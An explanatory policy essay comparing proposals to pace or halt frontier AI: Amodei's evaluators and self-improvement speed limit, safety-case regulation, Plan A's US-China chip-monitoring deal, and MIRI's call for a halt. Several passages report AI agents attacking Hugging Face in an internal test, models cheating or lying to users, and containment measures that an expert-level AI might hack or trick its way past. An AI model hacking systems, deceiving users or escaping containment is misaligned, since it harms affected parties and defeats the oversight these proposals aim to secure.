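Many people who build frontier models want a way to slow down without stopping. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signers said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

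In September, Amodei developed the idea into a plan in which outside evaluators would confirm that companies take enough time over safety. In November, he outlined a law that would make this compulsory.

### The three steps of September

Amodei's plan starts inside individual companies and ends with an agreement between governments:

1. Embedded evaluators: Every frontier company gives outside assessors roughly the access that an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
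2. Coordination among democracies: Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
3. Coordination with China: The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance, and keep their export controls on chips.

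Amodei writes that the steps need not happen strictly in order, but the later ones depend heavily on the first. If a company promises to slow down, its rivals have little reason to follow unless somebody they trust can inspect the company and confirm that it has slowed.

The third step combines cooperation with continued pressure. A longer American lead allows a longer slowdown, because America has more time for caution before China catches up. In November, Amodei asked Congress to pass three bills on chip controls, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

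Beijing has rejected these terms, but American companies could slow down without its consent. The forecasters and policy researchers at the AI Futures Project, who published Plan A, argue that this would slow China too. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier*. If they are right, Johnson overstates the downside of a moratorium, because China's progress would also slow. How much it would slow depends on how heavily Chinese developers rely on American work.

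### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei gives three reasons in the November essay: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are too great to give up, and he believes companies can build it safely. The second is partly personal, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

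The first reason counts only against a pause that China does not join. The second counts against any pause, but more strongly the longer the pause lasts. A six-month pause would delay cures by about six months, and people would die as a result, though far fewer than would die in a catastrophe that the pause prevented.

The third reason matters most because the other two depend on it. If nobody can build superintelligence safely, building it first brings no advantage and no cures. Amodei accepts this and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible, but he thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

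Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so on this view pacing at home can only be a start. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal.

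### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed

The heads of several rival companies backed the September essay within hours. In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Parekh (2026) lists Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters, and says Huang of Nvidia dissented.

Their support committed them to very little. Musk set no limit for his company, xAI, and Altman said only that OpenAI was considering a slowdown. Gibson reports that a week earlier, OpenAI had postponed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards. Postponing a launch protects the public from misuse, but the company can still use the model in-house to help build the next one.

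Google DeepMind has not obviously slowed down either. The day before Amodei's second essay, it credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Hassabis could sincerely want a limit on everyone and still decline to accept one alone. But DeepMind's conduct suggests that endorsements will not slow development unless there is also a rule.

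### Five principles for a law

In November, Amodei asked Congress for such a rule. The law he outlines would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and it rests on five principles:

1. Risk assessment: A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing: Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, test frontier models. The government can block a model that presents an unacceptable risk.
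3. Embedded evaluators: Every frontier company must admit them, whether it wants to or not.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement: A company must wait before it uses a much more capable model to improve future models.
5. Pacing: Once models reach certain levels of capability, companies cannot train or deploy them without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first two principles go further than Amodei's earlier proposals. In June he wanted the government to be able to block a model's release, and in November he also wanted it to be able to stop training and internal use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, for example, and a law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered that.

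The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei suggests starting with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. He wants to prevent a series of models from each building the next with no human understanding what is happening. He does not want to forbid all use of AI in AI research, since companies have used models for years to filter data and make their chips run more efficiently.

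A waiting period would limit the speed of that loop, even if each generation of AI halved the time needed to develop the next. If developers had to wait 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, there could be at most about four generations a year. A 60-day wait would allow about six, and a 14-day wait about 26.

Amodei would apply the rule to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could get around the ceiling by making many small improvements and arguing that none of them was significant. A regulator would need a good measure of capability to prevent this. Parekh notes that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure based on perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text.

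### How a safety-case rule would work

Lifland describes the fifth principle as pacing based on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, open to outside review, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Other dangerous industries already use them. In Britain, a company cannot operate an offshore oil platform until regulators accept its safety case.

To see roughly how Amodei's proposals would work together, suppose Congress has adopted them all and a company wants to train a model it expects to be much better at hacking than the last one.

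1. The company writes the safety case, because it knows the system best. It might claim that thieves cannot steal the model and that its monitoring would catch the model attacking other computers. It supports each claim with evidence, such as the results of practice break-ins and of tests on the previous model.
2. The embedded evaluators check that the evidence is genuine. If the company writes that it monitors all its agents, they look at whether it does.
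3. A government agency or a licensed evaluator runs its own tests and looks for holes in the argument.
4. The government decides. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" here, so that officials cannot block a model in secret or to punish a company they dislike.

If the safety case failed, the company could not go on to the next stage. It could improve its security, add safeguards or plan a weaker model, and then try again. It would need to update the case before using the model internally and again before selling it. Amodei compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of airliners. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the government should be able to reverse a release as well as block one.

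The hardest part of requiring proof of safety is judging a model that does not exist yet. Developers can use scaling laws to predict fairly well how capable a larger model will be overall, but not to predict specific behaviors, such as its agents starting to pass one another messages. An airliner's designers can calculate how much load a wing will bear, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for a model's behavior.

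Lifland concludes that contested judgment calls are unavoidable and would rather cap the compute companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than judge an argument, although a cap would also hold back some harmless research. Even so, Lifland wants the government to be able to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

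A safety-case rule also puts the burden of proof on the company, so serious doubt about a model's safety is enough to stop it. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress put that burden on the government instead. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

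A model that experts think has a 5% chance of escaping control within a year would surely fail a safety case, but officials would struggle to prove that the danger was imminent. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could even have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That is plausible, since a court might read a list of permitted grounds as ruling out all others.

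The draft leaked in October, and some safety advocates were "viscerally angry". Anthropic promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's June proposals into legal language and left out much that the company would like. He said the ideas on pacing were so new that his team was still working out whether they could become law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this reply and finds it inadequate, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for.

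Amodei's November standard, "an unacceptable risk to the public", is much broader than the draft's. But lawmakers vote on legal text, so the revised bill will be better evidence than the essay of what Anthropic wants.

### Which laws can already block a release

No American state has a safety-case rule for frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mainly require transparency, and Anthropic supported all three. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a stricter law might have missed them. He thinks transparency is no longer enough.

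"New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) compares the state laws, and "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois audits. "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (The Next Web, August 2026) describes the European Commission's powers.

| Law | In force | Main provisions | Can it block a release? |
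|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days; whistleblowers have protection | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours; fines reach $1 million for a first violation | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
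| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | The Commission can evaluate models and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, within the EU |

The state laws could still slow a careless company. A developer that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it risks a fine and a scandal, and from 2028 auditors in Illinois may notice. But a $1 million fine is trivial for a company that spends billions on its models, and a company that reports a serious danger in a model can still release it.

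The European Commission can keep a model off the EU market, which is a threat to companies that want European customers. But it does not license models in advance, so a company can release one first and face the consequences later. The Commission also has less power over what happens before release. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts internal testing outside the law, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports". The Commission may soon test that argument, as it plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg story that Reuters relayed in December.

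China's pre-release reviews are closer to licensing, but they also don't cover unreleased models. So none of these governments requires approval when a company uses an unreleased model to build the next one, which is the stage that worries Amodei most.

A federal law could add that requirement, but it could also replace some state AI laws, as the leaked draft would have done. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits, which addresses Bessent's complaint about liability.

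### What the companies have done voluntarily

"An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026) announced that Anthropic gave six METR employees the kind of access its own staff have. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

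In November, METR reported that help from AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast as they otherwise would (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). Until then, outsiders had relied largely on the companies' own descriptions of recursive self-improvement. Lawmakers can now track this figure, though it doesn't show whether self-improvement will speed up further.

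On 30 November, Amodei announced several further steps:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by then.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use it at once.
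- It stopped the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse.
- It moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others.
- It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

The steps address different dangers. Better classifiers stop customers from misusing a model but do nothing about a model that misbehaves inside the company. Stronger security makes it harder for anyone, including a foreign government, to steal the model. Only the training delay and the 14-day wait directly slow the development of new capabilities, and neither does so by much. Lifland's group expects the training delay to put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

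The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times attributes the gap to investors and the pressure to keep up with rivals. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says Anthropic may extend it. He has a fair argument for asking less of his own company than of the whole industry, since a company that waits alone falls behind. But the gap shows how little a company will do voluntarily, even when its chief executive is the best-known advocate of pacing.

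Some readers wondered whether the training delay was real. Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and be using the time and chips for the next stage of its normal cycle. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on such a public deception. METR's staff may also be able to notice it. Moving so many people to safety work is harder to explain as a publicity stunt, because it takes them away from the capability teams.

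Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have thought that the company would gain more from a reputation for caution than it would lose from a six-week delay, or that the delay would cost very little.

### Who should decide?

Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. He grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but points out that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public" and wants the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

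Karpf's sharpest criticism is of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but Karpf objects that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it. He also doubts that evaluators could stay independent when Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fraction of that will eventually apply for those jobs, he argues, and matching the salaries would make them depend on the industry's money. He expects them to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

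Amodei's November principles would address part of this. A law would require evaluators at every frontier company, so Anthropic could not dismiss METR if its findings were inconvenient. The government would have the power to act on the evaluators' findings. METR's report on self-improvement suggests that evaluators can publish significant findings even without such a law, though Anthropic had no obvious reason to suppress that report.

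Under the leaked draft, companies could still pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Ordinary auditors work on similar terms, as Arthur Andersen did when it approved Enron's misleading accounts. A client can still pressure its auditor under these terms, because it can hire a different one the next year. Congress could avoid this by charging the companies a fee and letting a regulator choose the evaluators.

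Karpf's objection is therefore a good reason to change Amodei's plan, but not an argument against pacing. A regulator independent of Anthropic could enforce the same waiting period and review the same safety cases. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm they cause.

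### Does pacing protect Anthropic's lead?

Chinese analysts and David Sacks have accused Anthropic of wanting rules that would hold back competitors. When Amodei first called for binding rules in June, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that he would face this charge and that some people would dismiss his warnings as marketing.

The charge fits some of the principles better than others. A duty to admit evaluators would require almost no change from Anthropic, which already has them, while xAI or Meta would have to catch up. Small companies, though, would not have to pay for stricter tests as long as the law applied only near the frontier.

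The waiting period would instead restrict whichever company has just built the most capable model. For 60 to 90 days, that company could not use the model to extend its lead, while a rival with a weaker model could keep using everything it has. If Anthropic leads, as Karpf believes, Amodei is asking for a rule that would restrict his own company more than most.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, made a different accusation. On 18 November it released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next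 Web's "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (November 2026). The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The signatories range from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. But their central charge is accurate, if incomplete. Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, and METR found that AI was nearly doubling the company's rate of progress.

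Amodei defends Anthropic's participation in the race by arguing that its competition makes the whole industry safer, which he calls the "race to the top". When people choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's decision to admit embedded assessors a month after Anthropic did fits this pattern, though by then the White House Accord had also called for outside audits.

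Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also speeds up the race to build more capable models, because its rivals have to match its models as well as its safety practices. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, and concedes in a footnote that a company can set a good example without leading, though less powerfully. A company that wanted only to improve safety could therefore accept second place, but it would have less influence and less money for research.

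The commenter Roger Dearnaley offers a more direct defense, with made-up numbers. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. If Anthropic stops alone, somebody else builds it and the chance falls to 60%. The sensible policy for Anthropic is then to keep going while asking the government to slow everyone down, which is roughly what Amodei does.

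The argument is valid, but it depends on Anthropic being much safer than its rivals, and Anthropic is poorly placed to judge that. The head of any other lab could make the same argument about their own company. If they all reason this way, they all keep going, even if they would all prefer to raise an 80% chance to 95%.

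## A verified US-China slowdown lasting a decade

Lifland and the other forecasters at the AI Futures Project want the United States and China to slow down under one agreement, because they expect safety work to take longer than the American lead will last. The project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, and describes it year by year. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the two governments delay it until 2040.

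The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast that ended either in human extinction or in a few people holding power permanently. Plan A, by contrast, is a recommendation. It assumes that American leaders choose well, then tries to predict how everyone else would respond. The group wrote it as a story because they think most AI policies prove unworkable once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) points out that nobody has worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth, and hopes to see competing scenarios. To the group's credit, the detail makes Plan A easy to criticize, but it can also make the plan look likelier than it is, because each step may be plausible even when the whole sequence is not.

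### The deal of 2029

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the two countries reach an agreement. By the late 2020s, a series of shocks has convinced the US government that it cannot control AI while the race continues. But its analysts warn that China would overtake the US if the US slowed down alone. The president therefore proposes joint regulation, and China agrees in 2029.

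According to Plan A, China has two reasons to sign. Its leaders share some American worries, including the speed of change and the possibility of extinction. China is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The plan would address Beijing's main complaint about Amodei's plan because it would let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. But the United States would have to give up its lead, which is what Johnson and Bessent most want to keep.

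The authors chose 2029 only to fit their story, and they do not want to wait that long. In December, Lifland wrote that an early American pause would show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If China was determined to race anyway, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

### Finding and moving the chips

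Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try as hard as they can to cheat. The authors build it around AI chips, because training a frontier model takes so many of them:

1. New chips: Only a few companies can design or make AI chips, and all of them are in the United States, China or countries under their strong influence. The two governments tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to the factories.
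2. Existing chips: Most are in data centers the size of small cities, which are hard to hide. Investigators trace the rest through the manufacturers' customer records.
3. Audited sites: The two countries move the chips to licensed data centers, or "whitesites". Each sends auditors to the other's sites, and monitoring technology shows them what the chips are doing.

According to Alexander, the authors expect to find 98.5% of existing chips. He applies the same figure to China's chips alone, but the share found there could be lower. For example, if China owned 15% of the world's chips and all of the missing 1.5% were there, 10% of China's chips would be hidden.

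A secret project's capabilities, though, depend on how many chips it has, not on their share of the national total. Alexander reports that a country training a military AI on the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The timetable depends on that estimate. A decade from 2029 ends in 2039, so if the true figure were seven years, a country that cheated could gain that advantage before the plan was complete.

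The monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready, Alexander writes. For a deal in 2029, engineers would therefore have to start by 2027 or 2028, possibly before the crisis that is supposed to persuade the politicians. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a blogger who disclaims any expertise, reports that the technology was not ready in December 2026. A treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools let the data centers reopen.

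### Opening the research

Inspectors who count chips cannot see what researchers have learned to do with them. Plan A therefore requires "total research transparency", meaning that AI companies make their research public. An essay in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence summarizes the case for this in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Under Plan A, anyone could examine how a company trains its models, whereas Amodei would let a few embedded evaluators look inside each company.

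Openness is also meant to spread power. If one company builds superintelligence first, the authors expect a tiny group, or even one person, to control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Those systems would give them options that include taking over the world. Better alignment would not solve this, because a perfectly obedient AI would help its owner take over. If research is public and many companies are about equally advanced, no one has sole control of superintelligence during those months.

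### The ceiling, the pause and the restart

In the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train stronger models inside the monitored data centers. The two governments set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together, at the same rate. Companies can still sell their models, and people everywhere can use them. Other countries agree to the rules in exchange for data centers, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

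Most of the progress comes from adding chips, while the governments hold back research into better algorithms. Inspectors can track chips in a licensed data center, but a better algorithm would also help anyone with hidden chips.

This is a slowdown only compared with runaway self-improvement. Alexander describes double-digit and even triple-digit annual economic growth, which pays for a "citizen's dividend" that rises from $25,000 per person a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. If one economy grew by 150% a year and an equally large one by 100%, the first would be about nine times bigger after ten years and could overpower the other. The governments therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor, so the deal regulates much of the economy as well as AI.

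In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause with AIs at about the level of top human experts. Alexander chooses this level because he thinks people can still contain such systems without fully trusting them. The data centers have such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious activity and report it to people. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

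"Top human" is an awkward limit because an AI can far surpass people at one task and trail them at another. A model with average judgment and extraordinary hacking skills might escape. The plan partly accounts for this, since developers would test whether the AIs could hack or trick their way out.

During the pause, the AIs work on alignment, at first under heavy suspicion. Once researchers are very sure that the AIs are aligned, which the authors guess could be around 2040, governments give the AIs the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders still make policy, but an aligned AI could refuse to launch the missiles. In the story, superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander says that the quick timing is for narrative flow, and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long.

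But that patience is possible only after the handover. Before it, Alexander wants to move quickly because hidden chips and political quarrels could undo the deal. If nobody trusted the AIs with nuclear weapons by 2040, the two governments would have to either go ahead without proof of safety or prolong an agreement that its designers expect to weaken.

### If one side breaks the deal

The proposed deterrent is "mutually assured compute destruction", a variation on the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that the United States would put almost all its data centers in Mongolia, and that its chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep running. If China caught the Americans cheating, it could stop sending the messages. Mongolia also borders China, so the data centers would presumably be within easy reach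 of Chinese forces. For the threat to be mutual, Chinese chips would have to be just as exposed.

Such a drastic arrangement is necessary because Plan A adds so many chips. If the deal collapsed in 2036 and both countries kept the chips, they would resume the race with a huge stockpile, which the research organization Forethought calls dry tinder. Recursive self-improvement could then go much faster than if they had never signed.

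How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. If runaway self-improvement was already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up a hundredfold could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented runaway self-improvement, leaving a 10% risk of extinction, Plan A could cause what it was supposed to prevent. People who are fairly optimistic about AI therefore have a good reason to prefer a more modest agreement.

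One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes a variant that would leave less computing power available for rapid AI progress. Governments would tightly restrict the supply of chips and accept that algorithms would keep improving, though more slowly. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. But better algorithms would let cheats do more with hidden chips, so those chips would become more dangerous each year.

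In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that vulnerable data centers could make a conflict more likely. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive a first strike. Vulnerable data centers might tempt a government to seize or sabotage them, or to strike first, and a false alarm could lead to their rapid destruction. Friedman also complains that the authors treat the host countries as convenient locations and forget their sovereignty.

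A country would gain little from a first strike if its rival could still switch off the attacker's chips. It would gain a lot if it had secretly found a way to keep them running, so both sides would need great confidence in the switches. False alarms are a more serious problem, but a shutdown done by withholding messages can be reversed, and governments could agree to try that before bombing anything. Friedman prefers smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for catastrophic capabilities and access to declared civilian data centers. These would be easier to agree on but would not slow anyone down much.

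A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argues that China should sign and then cheat, because the deal would slow America whether or not the secret project succeeded. This would be a good strategy if cheating carried no penalty, but under Plan A a country caught cheating could lose nearly all its legal compute for the sake of a secret project that had very little.

### Why not race, and why not stop for good?

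The authors compare Plan A with four other courses the United States could take. Timewell, a Japanese company, summarizes them on its blog:

- Plan B: Sabotage China's AI development.
- Plan C: Spend some of the American lead on safety.
- Plan D: Race at full speed.
- Plan S: Halt indefinitely.

The authors reject a race because they think AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years and have no adequate plan for controlling it. They do not expect the winner to have much of a lead, or to use it to improve safety. Their best guess is that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the danger but continue because each sees himself as the lesser evil. This is speculation about motives, but it closely resembles the argument Dearnaley made on Anthropic's behalf.

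They take a permanent halt more seriously. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty for a long halt, and Lifland would accept either such a halt or Plan A. Alexander mainly objects that agreements eventually break down. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. By his count, the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving during a halt, until a university's computers might be enough to train a dangerous AI. Meanwhile, the risk from other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would add up while people waited for AI that could help prevent them.

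Some critics object that the plan still ends in superintelligence. One commenter on the announcement puts the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98% if the major labs keep advancing in anything like the way they are now. Another would use a longer halt to make people more intelligent, arguing that humanity may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon.

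One of the scenario's authors replied that raising the whole world's intelligence that much would be very unlikely even within 60 years. Smarter people might also build superintelligence faster. But the author conceded that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The case for Plan A therefore depends on whether researchers would learn more about alignment in ten years with expert-level AIs than in several decades without them. Relying on those AIs is risky because they might be untrustworthy.

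### Does open research help the wrong people?

Under Plan A, American know-how reaches Chinese companies by design. It also reaches everyone else, including secret projects, which is a harder problem. The commenter with the 98% estimate fears that somebody will publish an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware, making audits of giant data centers useless. Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their success. The commenter wants security clearances for researchers, criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge, and a constant presence of Chinese officials in American labs and American officials in Chinese labs.

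The author replied that Plan A already includes significant efforts to slow work on algorithms. Restrictions on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge whether companies' safety cases are sound. Another commenter pointed out that if each country's officials sat in the other's labs, both governments would learn of the dangerous algorithm anyway, and either could run it in secret.

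The critic still thought the delay worthwhile, but estimated a 95% chance of extinction within three years even if only the two governments had the algorithm. If that estimate is right, secrecy would gain a little time but not much safety. Openness looks better as long as regulators can slow the discovery of new algorithms. If they can't, a secret project could use the world's best ideas without having to develop them, and the estimate that it would need more than a decade would be too optimistic.

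### Who would agree to this, and who would run it?

A reader of the announcement on the AI Futures Project's blog thinks the authors have assumed away the political obstacles to a deal. In the reader's view, American leaders would have to believe by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy cannot be separated from China policy, or they would have no reason to make a deal. But the reader expects a government frightened by such a race to take over the AI companies instead, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry.

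Governments could regulate AI companies very tightly without owning them, as they do with private nuclear power stations. But nationalization would be simpler to promise in an election than audited data centers in Mongolia. It would also put the technology in the hands of one state, which the plan is meant to prevent too.

Alexander answers that political change happens in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes what follows. Since he wrote that, AI has already produced one shock, the attack on Hugging Face. Afterward, Washington got a voluntary accord with the companies and further talks with Beijing, but nothing close to joint control of chips. The scenario involves several shocks, so this does not refute it, but it suggests that the next shock would have to be much worse to bring about joint control.

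Even willing governments would need a way to settle disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* praises the plan's openness but argues that it is only half a deal because it lacks decision procedures. Suppose American scientists concluded in 2038 that the AIs were safe and Chinese scientists disagreed. If both countries must agree to raise the ceiling, each seems to have a veto, and the more impatient one has a reason to leave the deal. Algorism calls Plan A the best blueprint anyone has published, but likewise says its weakest point is conduct rather than technology.

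In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander also disputes a claim by the reader who expects China to cheat, that the plan would be an unprecedented government intrusion into the economy, with the United States and China monitoring all compute. Inspectors could leave people's laptops alone because training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take about 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organize in secret. The largest successful training run on scattered hardware has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used AI chips.

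This is a good answer for the first years of a deal. But Alexander himself says that the amount of hardware needed for a dangerous AI will keep shrinking, and that stopping this entirely could require measures that look authoritarian. He would rather finish the plan before governments have to decide whether to adopt them.

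## An international halt until superintelligence can be built safely

Plan A aims for superintelligence around 2040. Supporters of a halt would set no date, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) urges governments to ban it now instead of "waiting for another warning shot". Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed bills to ban it, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

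### The case for stopping

Training a frontier model sets hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its behavior. Nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that developers are not on track to solve alignment before somebody builds a superintelligence. They point to failures at much easier tasks. Users can still trick leading models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and models sometimes cheat on assignments or lie to users. The MIRI researchers wrote this months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

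People learn from accidents with most technologies, but nobody could learn from one that killed everyone. The authors expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in systems already strong enough to make a failure permanent, so good results with weaker models might be little evidence that stronger ones are safe.

Slowing the race is not enough if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. The regulator who reviews a company's safety case doesn't know either, so the race still ends in an unaligned superintelligence, only a few years later. A very strict regulator could reject every safety case, but that would amount to a halt. One advantage of an outright ban is that officials would not have to keep refusing some of the world's richest companies.

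The argument doesn't depend on disaster being certain. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller and less likely disasters. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is gloomier, predicting "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

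Amodei has given odds of 10 to 25% that something goes catastrophically wrong, and he still wants to continue developing AI. Supporters of pacing expect developers to learn enough from each generation of models to make the next one safe. MIRI expects those lessons to stop being enough just as mistakes become fatal. Experiments on today's models cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about whether the results will carry over to much stronger models.

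### What the Statement on Superintelligence asks for

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed it.

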